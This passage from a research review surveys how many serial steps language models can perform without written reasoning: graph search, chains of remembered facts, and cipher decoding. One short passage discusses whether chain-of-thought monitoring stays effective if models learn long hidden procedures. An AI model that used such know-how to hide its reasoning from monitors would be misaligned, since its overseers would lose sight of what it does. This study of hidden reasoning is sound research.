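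Xu and colleagues also taught the small transformer the procedure directly. They first trained it to write out the path from the target back to the answer, then removed the written nodes one by one until only the answer was left. With two branches, the model then scored perfectly at every depth up to 6, although training on answers alone had failed at depth 4. This is good evidence that, for the simplest graphs, eight layers were enough and the obstacle was finding the method. The model still failed at depth 4 with three or more branches, and at depth 7 with two.

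The ceiling's exact position is less certain than its existence. Qwen3-32B learned depth 5 with four and five branches but not with two or three, and GPT-4o learned it with five and ten branches but not with four. Both models failed on smaller graphs and succeeded on larger ones, so depth alone doesn't decide the outcome. Luck in training probably plays a part, and more attempts might reach greater depths. The models also received very different amounts of training. Xu and colleagues say they can't rule out a higher ceiling for GPT-4o with more than 100 examples, though they doubt it because the model failed so abruptly.

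GPT-5.4's depth of seven is a different kind of measurement because the model saw three worked examples and did not train on the task. Its score reflects what it had already learned, from data that may well have contained both short and long chains.

### Training on a mixture of depths

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) obtained much greater depths from a small transformer. Their model sees a list of one-way links, a start and a goal, and must name the next node on a path to the goal. They measure difficulty by "lookahead", the number of steps the model must search ahead to tell the right path from the wrong ones. They trained the model on equal shares of every lookahead from 1 to 20, and it became nearly perfect at all of them.

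The gap between 3 and 20 is large, but the two experiments differ in more than the mixture of depths.

| | Xu and colleagues | Saparov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 8 | 6 |
| Depths in training | One | 1 to 20 |
| Training examples | 100,000, reused up to 500 times | 883 million |
| Tokens that each token can attend to | Itself and earlier ones | All |
| Graphs | Stars with equal branches | Varied graphs without loops |

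At least two of these differences could matter a great deal. A network trained on the same 100,000 graphs hundreds of times can memorise them, as the small transformer did, whereas a constant supply of new graphs makes memorising useless. Attention in both directions also lets each link in a shuffled list use information from every other link. In an ordinary language model, a link can't use information from links that come later in the list.

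Saparov and colleagues also examined how their model searches. Each node's stream holds a set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets, so the search distance can grow exponentially with the number of layers. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives a construction in which each added layer doubles this distance. Looking ahead twenty steps can therefore take fewer than twenty sequential steps. The trained model learned a faster method, as the small networks of Sanford and colleagues did for hops.

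A fairer comparison keeps the architecture and task the same and varies only the mixture of training problems. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) reports such an experiment with small transformers trained to apply functions one after another. A transformer trained on an equal mixture of one-, two- and four-function problems learned the four-function problems, while one trained only on four-function problems did not. This is the most direct evidence that easy examples help a network find a method it could already execute, though it covers only chains of four functions.

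The same paper also trained a simplified model in stages, on 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 16 hops. At each later stage, the model learned to combine two of the jumps it had learned in the previous stage, and it eventually solved the 16-hop problems perfectly. The easier problems helped because their solutions are parts of the solutions to the harder ones.

Graded training does not always work. Jin and colleagues trained ten small looped transformers on their assignment programs, lengthening the chains by one line whenever accuracy passed 90%. Only six of the ten reached 16 lines. Saparov and colleagues found that larger graphs were harder to learn even with a good mixture, and that larger models did not solve the problem.

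A network also doesn't automatically extend its method far beyond its training examples. When Saparov and colleagues trained a model on lookaheads of up to 12, it could also handle 13 and 14 but nothing longer. Similarly, a second experiment in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* found that small transformers trained to match nested brackets could handle deeper nesting when their training examples were deeper. Models trained on up to 2 levels could handle 2, and those trained on up to 8 could handle 9 to 12. Networks with 2 layers did about as well as those with 12, so bracket matching evidently doesn't need a layer for each level. The experiment therefore shows the effect of training but not how many serial steps a network can execute.

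A network trained only on long chains may score above chance without having learned to follow them. In *Reproducing Recurrent Transformers*, Berni, Vullo and Kavuncu (2026) trained small models only on 32-hop problems with four possible answers. A transformer that applied one layer six times scored 66%, and an ordinary six-layer transformer scored 61%. But a single-layer transformer, which is very unlikely to have followed 32 hops, scored 47%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. The problems probably contain statistical cues that all the models could use. Each result also comes from a single training run.

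### What ordinary training leaves out

Pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, is more like training on a mixture of depths than on a single depth, because ordinary text contains many short chains of reference. The results from mixed training suggest that this should help models find the method, but the thirteen base models got no further than about two lines.

One possible explanation is that long chains are too rare in text. Saparov and colleagues also trained a model on graphs generated without controlling their difficulty. Most of these graphs needed a lookahead of only one or two, and those needing more were exponentially rarer. The model did badly at a lookahead of five, even though it had seen such graphs in training. Similarly, pretrained models may have the components needed to follow longer chains, but their training may rarely have required using them. The OLMo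 checkpoints fit this explanation, but no experiment has yet varied the share of long chains in a model's pretraining text.

How reassuring the short chains are depends on the explanation for them. Xu and colleagues argue that monitoring benefits when long hidden procedures are hard to discover, because a model that can't find one has to write its steps down. Their argument is strongest for tasks where training rewards only the final result and includes no easier versions. It is weaker where a developer trains on problems of graded difficulty, even without meaning to teach hidden reasoning. For reference chains, fewer than 20,000 short programs and a change to one layer were enough to extend a model's reach from three lines to more than 24.

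## Testing chains of remembered facts

The question "What element has the atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" depends on two facts that the prompt doesn't supply, so a model that must answer at once has to recall both from its weights. Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. The number 86 is the bridge value, which is the result of the first lookup and the input to the second. If the intermediate result is a person or a place, researchers call it the bridge entity.

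Models do much worse on chains of remembered facts than on chains given in the prompt. In January 2026, the best model in the most careful test correctly answered 60% of two-hop questions, about a third of three-hop questions and almost no four-hop questions. GPT-6 Astra, which came out later that year, seems to manage four or five hops.

### Why late recall is a problem

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) cites evidence that transformers store a fact mostly in the MLPs of a few neighbouring layers. A model can therefore look the fact up only while the residual stream passes through those layers, whereas a table in the prompt is available at every layer.

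Suppose a model stores Tesla's age at death in layer 10 and the name of element 86 in layer 20. It can retrieve 86 in layer 10 and use it to retrieve "radon" in layer 20. If the locations are swapped, the model retrieves 86 ten layers after the only layer where it could have looked up the element's name. It then fails even though it stores both facts and may have plenty of layers left. Writing down 86 solves the problem, because the next pass starts again from the lowest layer.

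If a model stored each fact once, at a random layer, half of all pairs would be in the right order. Balesni and colleagues conclude that accuracy would be about 50% if order were the only obstacle, and higher if the model stored some facts more than once. By the same reasoning, three facts would be in the right order one time in 6, and four facts one time in 24.

Answering directly also takes more capacity. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves a lower bound on the combination of parameters and embedding width that a transformer needs to answer k-hop questions without writing down the intermediate steps. If the model can write them down, the requirement drops to that of a single-hop question.

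### Finding the bridge inside a model

Early studies looked for signs that models recall the bridge entity at all. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues used 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. They used the logit lens to measure how close the residual stream at the end of the song's title was to producing his name, then replaced the title with "Thriller" and measured again. In Meta's LLaMA-2 models, the original wording scored higher in up to 71% of prompts for the 7-billion-parameter model and 78% for the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 50% by chance.

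To test the second hop, they nudged the stream towards Stevie Wonder and checked whether the model's predictions became more like those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened in at most 64% of prompts for the smallest model and 61% for the largest, so although larger models were better at recalling the bridge, they were no better at using it. Both tests succeeded in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. The evidence is modest because any change in the right direction counted as a success, however small. The results also varied a lot between types of question.

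Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, measured the layers at which the intermediate and final results of two-step questions appear. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the intermediate result, or bridge, is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They copied a token's residual stream into a second prompt that led the model to describe the entity the stream represented. When the 32-layer LLaMA 3 8B answered such questions correctly, the bridge first became readable at layer 8.9 on average and the answer at layer 13.5. When the model knew both facts but failed to combine them, the averages were 11.9 and 17.2.

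This fits the idea that late recall causes failures, but in two of the six models, the bridge appeared slightly earlier in failures than in successes.

Biran and colleagues then tested the idea with a method they call back-patching. They took the stream from a later layer, put it back into an earlier layer at the same token and let the model continue. This lets the model reuse layers it has already passed. Back-patching at the end of the first hop corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model. A failure counted as corrected if any combination of layers gave the right answer, and a 32-layer model has 496 combinations, so some of these successes may be luck. Even so, many of the models evidently stored the knowledge they needed in layers that the bridge reached too late.

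An intervention can also show whether a model uses the bridge. *MicroLens* (2026) examined how Gemma-3-4B completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Replacing the internal signal for Texas with the one for California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. The model correctly answered only 25 of 46 questions about American cities and 30 of 51 about cities elsewhere. In most of its errors, it gave the bridge instead of the answer, such as "Florida" for Tampa. Late recall would produce such errors, but they could have other causes. *Opening the Black Box* describes a study in which the signal for the bridge in high layers was so strong that it outweighed the signal for the answer.

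### Countries and years

These studies did not show how often models succeed when they can't rely on remembered associations. Yang and colleagues tested this with SOCRATES, the dataset built to exclude such associations, and found that success depends heavily on the type of bridge. The best models' composability was 80% when the bridge was a country but only 5% when it was a year.

Composability over the whole dataset was about 8%, so questions whose bridge is a country must have been a small minority. The same models would have looked far more capable on a dataset with more of them. The bridge in the Tesla question is a number, so that question is more like the ones about years.

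### Facts taught by fine-tuning

Filtering a training corpus can't rule out every shortcut, so Balesni and colleagues tested models on invented facts. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They then asked two-hop questions, such as which city Russ's spouse was born in. The training data covered 693 such chains, with 30 paraphrases of each question and answer. For 450 of the chains, it also included the two-hop question, so that the models could learn to combine facts. The researchers tested the models on the two-hop questions for the other 243 chains.

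| Where the two facts came from | Two-hop questions without written working |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | Chance |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Above chance |
| Both invented, in the same prompt | Above chance |
| One invented, one known from pretraining | About 20% correct |

In the first condition, the models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and did well on two-hop questions when they could write out their reasoning. Without written reasoning, the right answer was no more likely than an answer to another question in the test.

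A model that learned both facts from the same document may not need two hops to answer correctly. Balesni and colleagues point out that it can learn to predict "Showing" directly from "Russ" if the two names occur together. The last condition avoids this problem. For example, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. No document could have linked the person to the creator, so the model had to use the bridge. It could recall only about 65% of the second facts, so a score of 20% corresponds to a composability of roughly 30%.

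Balesni and colleagues also tested whether models failed completely with two invented facts because the facts were stored in the wrong order across layers. They trained the first fact of each chain only into layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B and the second only into layers 12 to 24. Accuracy stayed at chance, so storing the facts in the right order is not sufficient. Accuracy also stayed at chance when training rewarded the model for representing the bridge at the end of the phrase that describes it.

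To chain two remembered facts, a model may need to represent the entity that links them in two forms. When it learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output. To look up where Hay was born, it needs "Hay" as an input, and the two internal representations may not match.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) strongly supports this explanation. In one type of test, Shi fine-tunes a model to change a person's citizenship to Japan, then asks it for the head of state of that person's country. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters recalled their new facts at least 97% of the time, but with plain fine-tuning they correctly answered only 30% of two-hop questions that used a new fact as the bridge. Before the change, they had correctly answered 51% to 54% of the matching questions about their original facts.

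Shi then replaced the residual stream at the bridge with the one the original model produces when it reads the new country's name in a neutral sentence. On a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions, this raised the accuracy of fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B from 21–28% to about 55%. The second hop already worked, but the first had not supplied the bridge in a form the second could use. When Shi trained the models to represent new facts in this form from the start, they scored 62–71%, higher than on their original facts.

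In the unedited Qwen2.5-7B, inserting the bridge entity helped in layers 2 to 10 of 28 but failed in late layers. A model therefore has to overcome two separate obstacles, recalling the entity too late and representing it in the wrong form.

The same mismatch may affect models trained from scratch. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) used questions whose bridge had not appeared in any two-hop training example. Ordinary and looped transformers answered almost none of them. Zhang and Chen then built three versions of a looped model that passes the bridge to the second loop as a token embedding, the form in which a model first receives a word. Two of them became almost perfect when trained only to predict answers. When a model of this kind was trained to predict every token, as language models are, its accuracy rose and then fell, although it still recalled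 both facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also reports that models fail when the second hop falls outside the two-hop training examples, even if they know the fact.

Balesni and colleagues conclude that earlier evidence was mixed because experiments can overestimate or underestimate models' abilities. Overestimates can occur with questions about real facts, since the answer or the link may be in the training data. Tests with invented facts can underestimate models because fine-tuning does not store knowledge the way pretraining does. Shi's results support this second concern. A model's failure to combine newly taught facts is weak evidence of what it can do with facts it learned in pretraining.

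### Chains of two, three and four natural facts

In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt published a dataset designed to avoid both errors. It combines facts that models already know in ways that no earlier text is likely to have done. Each question starts with a fact that is a whole number, such as a person's age at death, the atomic number of an element or a state's number of seats in the House of Representatives. The number then selects an element, a US state by the order in which it joined the union, or the winner of a Nobel Prize, an Oscar or the Miss America title in a given year. Further hops may lead to a state's flower or motto, or to a winner's date of birth.

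A three-hop question might ask for the flower of the state whose place in the order of admission to the Union equals Mozart's age at death. Mozart died at 35, the 35th state is West Virginia, and its flower is the rhododendron.

With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 96.8% of the questions correctly, and it got 99.7% of the single hops right. Missing knowledge therefore can't explain its low scores without reasoning. The next table shows the effect of filler that counts from 1 to 300.

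| Model | 2 hops, no filler | 2 hops, filler | 3 hops, no filler | 3 hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

The much older GPT-4 scored 9.7% on two hops and 3.9% on three. On four hops, every model scored at or near chance. Opus 4 did better than the newer Opus 4.5. Repeating the question helped about as much as adding filler. As in Greenblatt's mathematics tests, Gemini 3 Pro may have used undisclosed reasoning, but its failure on four hops is evidence against this.

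Filler adds no layers, so it may help by giving the model more token positions to recall a fact in an earlier layer or more reliably. These two explanations can't be distinguished using these scores.

Gemini's 34% on three hops is about twice the one in six expected if a model stored each fact once at a random layer. It may store many facts in several places, or in a helpful order. Its scores also fall faster than they would if each extra hop carried the same risk of error. Its score fell by a factor of 0.57 from two hops to three, and the same factor would give about 19% on four hops, well above chance. The steeper fall is consistent with the model running out of usable layers, although the four-hop questions also use somewhat different combinations of facts.

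### Adding facts is easier than chaining them

A model that has to recall several facts and add them can recall them in parallel, because no fact depends on another. Greenblatt tested this with sums such as the atomic number of one element plus the age at which someone died. Gemini 3 Pro got 89% of two-fact sums right with filler and 86.7% without it. Opus 4.5 got 85.7% right when the prompt repeated the question.

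He then asked for the element whose atomic number equals the sum, which adds a lookup that can only happen after the addition. Accuracy fell to 36% for Gemini 3 Pro and 7.3% for Opus 4.5. The two sets of questions did not use exactly the same facts, but that is unlikely to explain such large drops.

The same contrast appears in two questions that the AI researcher Leo Gao posed in January 2023 to test his prediction that models would keep struggling to combine facts. One asks for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 answered it correctly in all 128 attempts. The other asks for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Opus 4.5 failed in all 128 attempts, while Gemini succeeded about 20% of the time without filler and 80% with it.

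Longer sums do become harder. With six facts, Gemini's answer was within 10 of the correct total 75% of the time, where the total was typically close to 300. Greenblatt had expected an even larger advantage for adding over chaining. The remaining difficulty may come partly from the arithmetic, since the model has to add the numbers as well as recall them.

### Ways to be right without chaining

Greenblatt mainly guards against memorised pairs of subject and answer by joining unrelated topics. A biography of Tesla may well give his age at death but is unlikely to mention radon. Biran and colleagues instead discarded a question if the model still answered it correctly after they removed either the subject or the first relation. For example, they dropped the question about Imagine if the model completed "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono". This check misses memorised pairs that the model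 recalls only when it sees the full question.

A model's internals can provide further evidence. *Opening the Black Box* reports that models form a representation of the bridge when they combine facts, but not on questions that allow shortcuts.

To limit guessing, Greenblatt chose templates with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common one would score below 5%. He did the same for the intermediate values, since a model that guesses a likely one might still reach the right answer. GPT-4's 3.9% on three-hop questions is therefore no evidence of chaining, and Opus 4's 7% is weak evidence. Gemini's 34% is far too high to come from guessing.

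Some chains contain fewer hops than they seem to. "The 17th US president" is such a common description of Andrew Johnson that a model may treat it as his name. A question about the 17th president's birthday then takes one lookup instead of two. Greenblatt tried to leave out phrases like this, but familiarity is a matter of degree.

The choice of facts still affects the scores. On a subset of better-known facts, with only elements and the order of states as second hops, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. Greenblatt tentatively suggests that Gemini is unusually good at remembering award winners, whom the subset left out. A two-hop score therefore measures how well a model chains particular facts, and even the ranking of models can depend on which facts are chosen.

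### The same chains in memory and in the prompt

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) compared remembered facts with facts in the prompt, using questions with up to six hops. Their chains come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and use 30 relations such as director, founder and father. They removed chains in which the database directly linked two entities that were not neighbours in the chain. For the memory test, they also removed any chain containing a fact the model didn't know.

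The prompt version uses an invented name for every entity and mixes in 16 other chains with the same relations. The results below are for recent DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with reasoning switched off.

| Hops | Facts in the prompt, invented names | Facts in memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 37–64% |
| 3 | At least 94% | not given |
| 4 | 81% for Kimi | At most 12% |
| 6 | 4–29% | 2–6% |

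The models knew every fact in the memory test, so the large gap at two hops must come from recalling and connecting the facts. The best score at two hops was 64%. If each extra hop succeeded at that rate, the score at four hops would be about 26%, but the actual scores were at most 12%. Scores fell similarly steeply on Greenblatt's dataset, even though he used different facts and models.

When the prompt gave the facts under their real names, the models could also use their memory, and accuracy at six hops rose to between 36% and 71%. Familiar names may also have let them skip some links, even though the database had no direct connection between the entities. Invented names give a cleaner measure of how well a model follows a chain, though real names are closer to ordinary use, where a prompt often mentions things the model already knows about.

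### GPT-6 Astra and the case for looping

In September 2026, Subramani wrote 24 prompts, most of them long chains of facts, and ran each at least 20 times on GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Subramani instructed both models to answer with their first token, and the interface reported no reasoning tokens. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

One chain starts with the city where Albert Einstein was born. The model has to find the longest river through that city, the last national capital downstream, the inventor that capital's airport is named after, the number of letters in the inventor's surname, and the element with that atomic number. Subramani shortened the chain by supplying one intermediate result at a time.

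| Starting point in the question | Steps left | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's birth city | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |

The first row is weak evidence that Astra can take six steps. Most surnames have between four and ten letters, so a model that guessed among the seven corresponding elements would be right about one time in seven. Astra's 20% is only four correct answers in 20 runs. The scores with four and five steps are much too high for random guessing. But all four versions have the same answer, so a model that tended to name that element would score higher on every version.

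Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when at least one involves a fairly rare fact, and Sol's at two or three. He calls the study unsystematic, and it has far fewer questions than Greenblatt's dataset. Because he made up the questions himself, Astra is unlikely to have memorised the answers, though it might still have skipped some steps. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* independently supports a large improvement, reporting much higher scores on a range of serial tasks that includes n-hop lookups.

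Subramani suspects that recurrent depth is responsible. If Astra does loop, it can recall a bridge late in the first loop and still use it in the second to look up a fact stored in an early layer. Back-patching let smaller models do something similar. Looping could then help much more with remembered facts than the modest increase in depth suggests, because the facts would no longer need to be stored in the right order.

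*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* had already proposed looping as a way to align the representations in different layers, and *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) had studied it for the same kind of failure. But the ordinary looped models that Zhang and Chen trained still failed when the bridge had not appeared in two-hop questions during training, so repeating the layers does not by itself put the bridge into a usable form. Astra also differs from Sol in its training, and OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater general ability. Subramani's prompts can't separate these explanations, because the two finished models differ in many ways.

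## Testing the decoding of ciphers

The tests of remembered facts used questions in plain English, but a tester can also hide the question in a cipher. For example, moving each letter of CAT three places forward in the alphabet gives FDW.

A cipher test can involve three tasks. The model may have to find the rule, for example by working out from a few samples that each letter was shifted by three. It has to apply the rule, which turns FDW back into CAT. It may also have to use the decoded word, perhaps to answer how many legs the animal has. Many tests give a single score for two or three of these tasks together, so readers can't tell from a low score which task the model failed or whether a shortage of serial steps contributed.

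### Letters that decode in parallel

If A counts as 0, B as 1 and so on up to Z as 25, FDW becomes 5, 3, 22. Subtracting 3 from each number gives 2, 0, 19, which is CAT. In general, the plain letter in position i is

pᵢ = cᵢ − s (mod 26),

where cᵢ is the cipher letter in that position, s is the shift, and "mod 26" means that the count wraps around from A to Z. The formula for one letter contains no other letter, so a message of 3,000 letters takes more work than FDW but no more serial steps.

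Long messages are still harder to get entirely right. A model that decodes each letter correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, gets 94% of three-letter words right but only 13% of 100-letter messages. A fall in accuracy with length is therefore not evidence that a model has too few layers.

The Vigenère cipher, which takes its shifts from the letters of a repeating keyword, can also be decoded in parallel. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, gives the model the keywords and makes the problems harder by stacking several ciphers. Some stacks reduce to a single cipher, so the number of ciphers isn't necessarily the number of serial steps. A shift of 3 followed by a shift of 5 is a shift of 8, and two Vigenère ciphers with keywords of three and four letters are equivalent to one with a twelve-letter keyword.

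### A cipher that only looks serial

An autokey cipher seems to force a solver to decode the letters in order. In one version, each letter's shift is the previous plain letter, and a key letter supplies the first shift. With the key letter D, the word CODE becomes FQRH:

| Plain letter | C | O | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | D (3) | C (2) | O (14) | D (3) |
| Cipher letter | F | Q | R | H |

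The obvious way to decode FQRH is to subtract D from F to get C, then C from Q to get O, and so on. Each step uses the result of the one before:

pᵢ = cᵢ − pᵢ₋₁ (mod 26).

But pᵢ₋₁ is itself cᵢ₋₁ − pᵢ₋₂. Substituting again and again removes all the plain letters from the right-hand side and leaves an alternating sum:

pₙ = cₙ − cₙ₋₁ + cₙ₋₂ − … ± c₁ ∓ key (mod 26).

For the last letter of FQRH, this gives 7 − 17 + 16 − 5 + 3 = 4, which is E. Every number in the sum is visible from the start, so a model can decode the letter without first working through the serial chain. It only has to add the letters in every second position and subtract the rest, modulo 26, which takes a constant number of layers. A trained model might not find this sum, but the small transformers that He and colleagues trained did learn a similar one for lists of 128 elements.

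The shortcut exists because every step is a subtraction. If each cipher letter instead selected an arbitrary substitution table that turned the previous plain letter into the next one, decoding the last letter would require composing all the tables in order. The tables must fit together so that every message can be encoded, but this leaves many choices. In general, the task includes products like those in the group A5, for which nobody knows a constant-depth method, although combining neighbouring tables in pairs still keeps the number of rounds small.

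The form of the answer matters as much as the cipher. If a model writes out the decoded message letter by letter, it can read each letter before producing the next, so even composed tables take only one hidden step per letter. To test several hidden steps in a row, a tester has to ask for only the last letter, or for something that depends on it.

### Steps carried out and answers guessed

The first careful studies of language models and ciphers used simple shift ciphers. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on decoding 100 sentences at each of the 25 possible shifts. The prompt gave the shift and an example, so the models only had to apply the rule.

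GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences correctly with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and at least half with a shift of 13. It decoded less than 3% with any other shift, including 2% with a shift of 2, although all 25 shifts require the same calculation. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common ones on the web. Forum users hide spoilers with a shift of 13, and writers who explain ciphers often use Julius Caesar's shift of 3. GPT-4 seems to have learned three particular codes rather than a general method.

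Accuracy also depended on how likely the message was. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of jumbled ones. When the correct answer ended with "a bridge of their owl", it wrote "own" instead of "owl". On a set of sentences that each contained one such unlikely word, both models gave the more likely sentence more often than the correct one. With unfamiliar shifts, GPT-4 sometimes produced an unrelated famous quotation, such as "To be or not to be".

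In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) asked three models to decode shift ciphers of single seven-letter words, ranging from real words such as "shrines" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". Without written working, GPT-4 got every word wrong for most shifts. When it decoded one letter per line, it averaged 32%. It was almost perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters, also with written working, so it could evidently do the arithmetic but had difficulty handling letters. Its failure without working probably wasn't caused by having too few layers, since each letter can be decoded independently.

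When GPT-4 wrote out its working, its accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12, then recovered towards 25, with a spike at the familiar shift of 13. Moving back 25 places is the same as moving forward one, so the shortest distance for a shift of s is the smaller of s and 26 − s. This distance predicted GPT-4's errors even after the researchers allowed for how often each shift appears online. At shifts of 20 to 23, GPT-4 often moved the short distance in the wrong direction, for example 4 places back instead of 4 forward.

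Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that each written line involves several implicit steps, any of which can go wrong. This is plausible, but the evidence comes only from GPT-4's output. If the model did a single subtraction and was less accurate with larger numbers, its scores would form much the same curve, so the effect of shift size does not measure the number of serial steps.

The next table compares GPT-4's letter-by-letter working with its final answers for two shifts. It is derived from the counts they published, and each row covers 100 words.

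| Shift | Words | Working correct | Final answer correct | Final answer correct despite wrong working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Common | 26 | 53 | 34 |
| 4 | Nonsense | 21 | 8 | 1 |
| 13 | Common | 16 | 70 | 55 |
| 13 | Nonsense | 16 | 26 | 19 |

With a shift of 13, GPT-4's steps were equally reliable for common and nonsense words, with every letter right for 16 of each. But its final answers were right for 70 common words and 26 nonsense words. A model that has written S, T, A, Z can still guess that the word is STAY. GPT-4 also got some nonsense words right after making wrong steps, perhaps because it had also memorized the shift-13 code.

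When a model isn't allowed to write out its working, a tester can judge only its final answer, so the answer must be one the model can't guess. The easy English problems in *NOLLI* meet this requirement because their answers are random strings of 20 to 24 letters. Its harder Korean problems draw on about 300 real compound nouns per level, and a model may be able to guess the whole noun after decoding a few syllables.

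Prabhakar and colleagues also told GPT-4 to go through the same lines but write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter. Accuracy dropped back to about its level without written working. GPT-4 needed to write out the letters themselves. Extra positions to compute in did not help it, just as filler tokens later failed to help it with arithmetic.

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. On likely sentences, o1 was about as accurate with the rare shift of 12 as with the common shift of 13, but it used far more reasoning tokens for the rare shift.

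### Words replaced throughout a prompt

Those models knew the rule and could write out what they decoded. *ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) removed both advantages. It tests in-context learning (ICL), which means picking up a task from examples in the prompt. A typical prompt contains 20 product reviews, each labeled positive or negative, and one more review for the model to label. The cipher replaces part of the vocabulary with unrelated tokens, so every "love" might become "today" and every "school" "apple". The prompt never mentions a rule. Since the answer is just a label, the model has to find the rule, apply it and use the result without writing any of it down.

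A correct label is weak evidence that a model decoded the cipher, because the words left unchanged also contain clues. The researchers therefore built an irreversible version as a control. It replaces the same words but picks a new random substitute each time a word such as "love" occurs, so there is no rule to find. If models are more accurate on the reversible version, the advantage must come from its consistent substitutions.

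They swapped tokens only with others of similar frequency and left punctuation unchanged. Where possible, they chose examples that contained the review's replaced words, so that the model had a chance to learn what those words stood for.

The table gives accuracy with 20 examples, first for the irreversible version and then for the reversible one. SST-2 and the Amazon reviews are sentiment tasks with two labels. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the best of four continuations of a text, and in WinoGrande, it chooses which of two nouns a pronoun refers to.

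| Task and share of vocabulary replaced | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, 50% | 58.3 → 63.1 | 69.0 → 73.5 | 67.7 → 72.7 | 70.5 → 74.2 |
| Amazon reviews, 60% | 64.7 → 72.3 | 72.6 → 77.9 | 77.2 → 80.2 | 80.8 → 85.0 |
| HellaSwag, 30% | 29.7 → 31.9 | 52.8 → 62.3 | 25.9 → 26.1 | 37.1 → 36.6 |
| WinoGrande, 10% | 53.7 → 55.5 | 61.3 → 62.5 | 53.4 → 53.1 | 63.5 → 63.5 |

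The reversible version scored higher in 13 of the 16 comparisons, lower in two and the same in one. The gaps were small but consistent, particularly for sentiment. Fang and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B and an instruction-tuned 8B model, for a total of six models. Both scored higher than the basic 8B model on both versions, but the gap between the versions stayed about the same.

Llama 3.1 8B's gap on Amazon reviews grew from 4.7 points with five examples to 10.1 with 50, but its gaps on HellaSwag and WinoGrande did not grow with more examples. On the Amazon reviews, the gap was widest when the cipher replaced 40% to 60% of the vocabulary. Fewer replacements left little to decode, and many more made the reviews almost impossible to understand.

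But a gap can arise without decoding. If "today" keeps turning up in positive reviews, a model can learn to associate it with the positive label without ever connecting it with "love". Such associations help with sentiment but are of little use for continuing a text or resolving a pronoun. On those tasks, the only gap above 2.2 points is Qwen2.5's 9.5 points on HellaSwag, which is the hardest to explain by a link between words and labels. Even there, consistent substitution has another advantage, because a word that occurs twice in a passage still looks like the same word.

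Fang and colleagues also looked for decoding inside Llama 3.1 8B. They chose 30 common words, gave each a fixed substitute and applied the logit lens just before each substitute appeared. At first the model ranked the original word higher as the next token. After it had seen more replacements, its later layers ranked the substitute higher. The irreversible cipher produced no such trend.

They describe this evidence as promising but weak. It suggests that the model had picked up the substitution, but it concerns which word the model expected next, not how it interpreted "today" when that word appeared. Repetition may also explain part of the change, since the substitute recurs in the prompt and the original never appears. Finding "love" in the model's activations at the word "today", and showing that removing it changes the label, would be much better evidence of decoding.

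Newer models show gaps of a similar size on a related test. *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026) gives models sentences in another language with English translations and asks about the grammar of that language. Gemma 4 recognised 64% of the 127 languages in plain text, but none when a cipher disguised them. With 128 sentence pairs, attaching the translations to the wrong sentences lowered accuracy by 5.3 points for Gemma 4 and 6.1 for Qwen3.6. Leaving out the English lowered it by 4.3 and 3.5 points. So both models made some use of how the sentences matched their translations, even when they could not rely on knowing the language.

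### Recovering an unknown cipher

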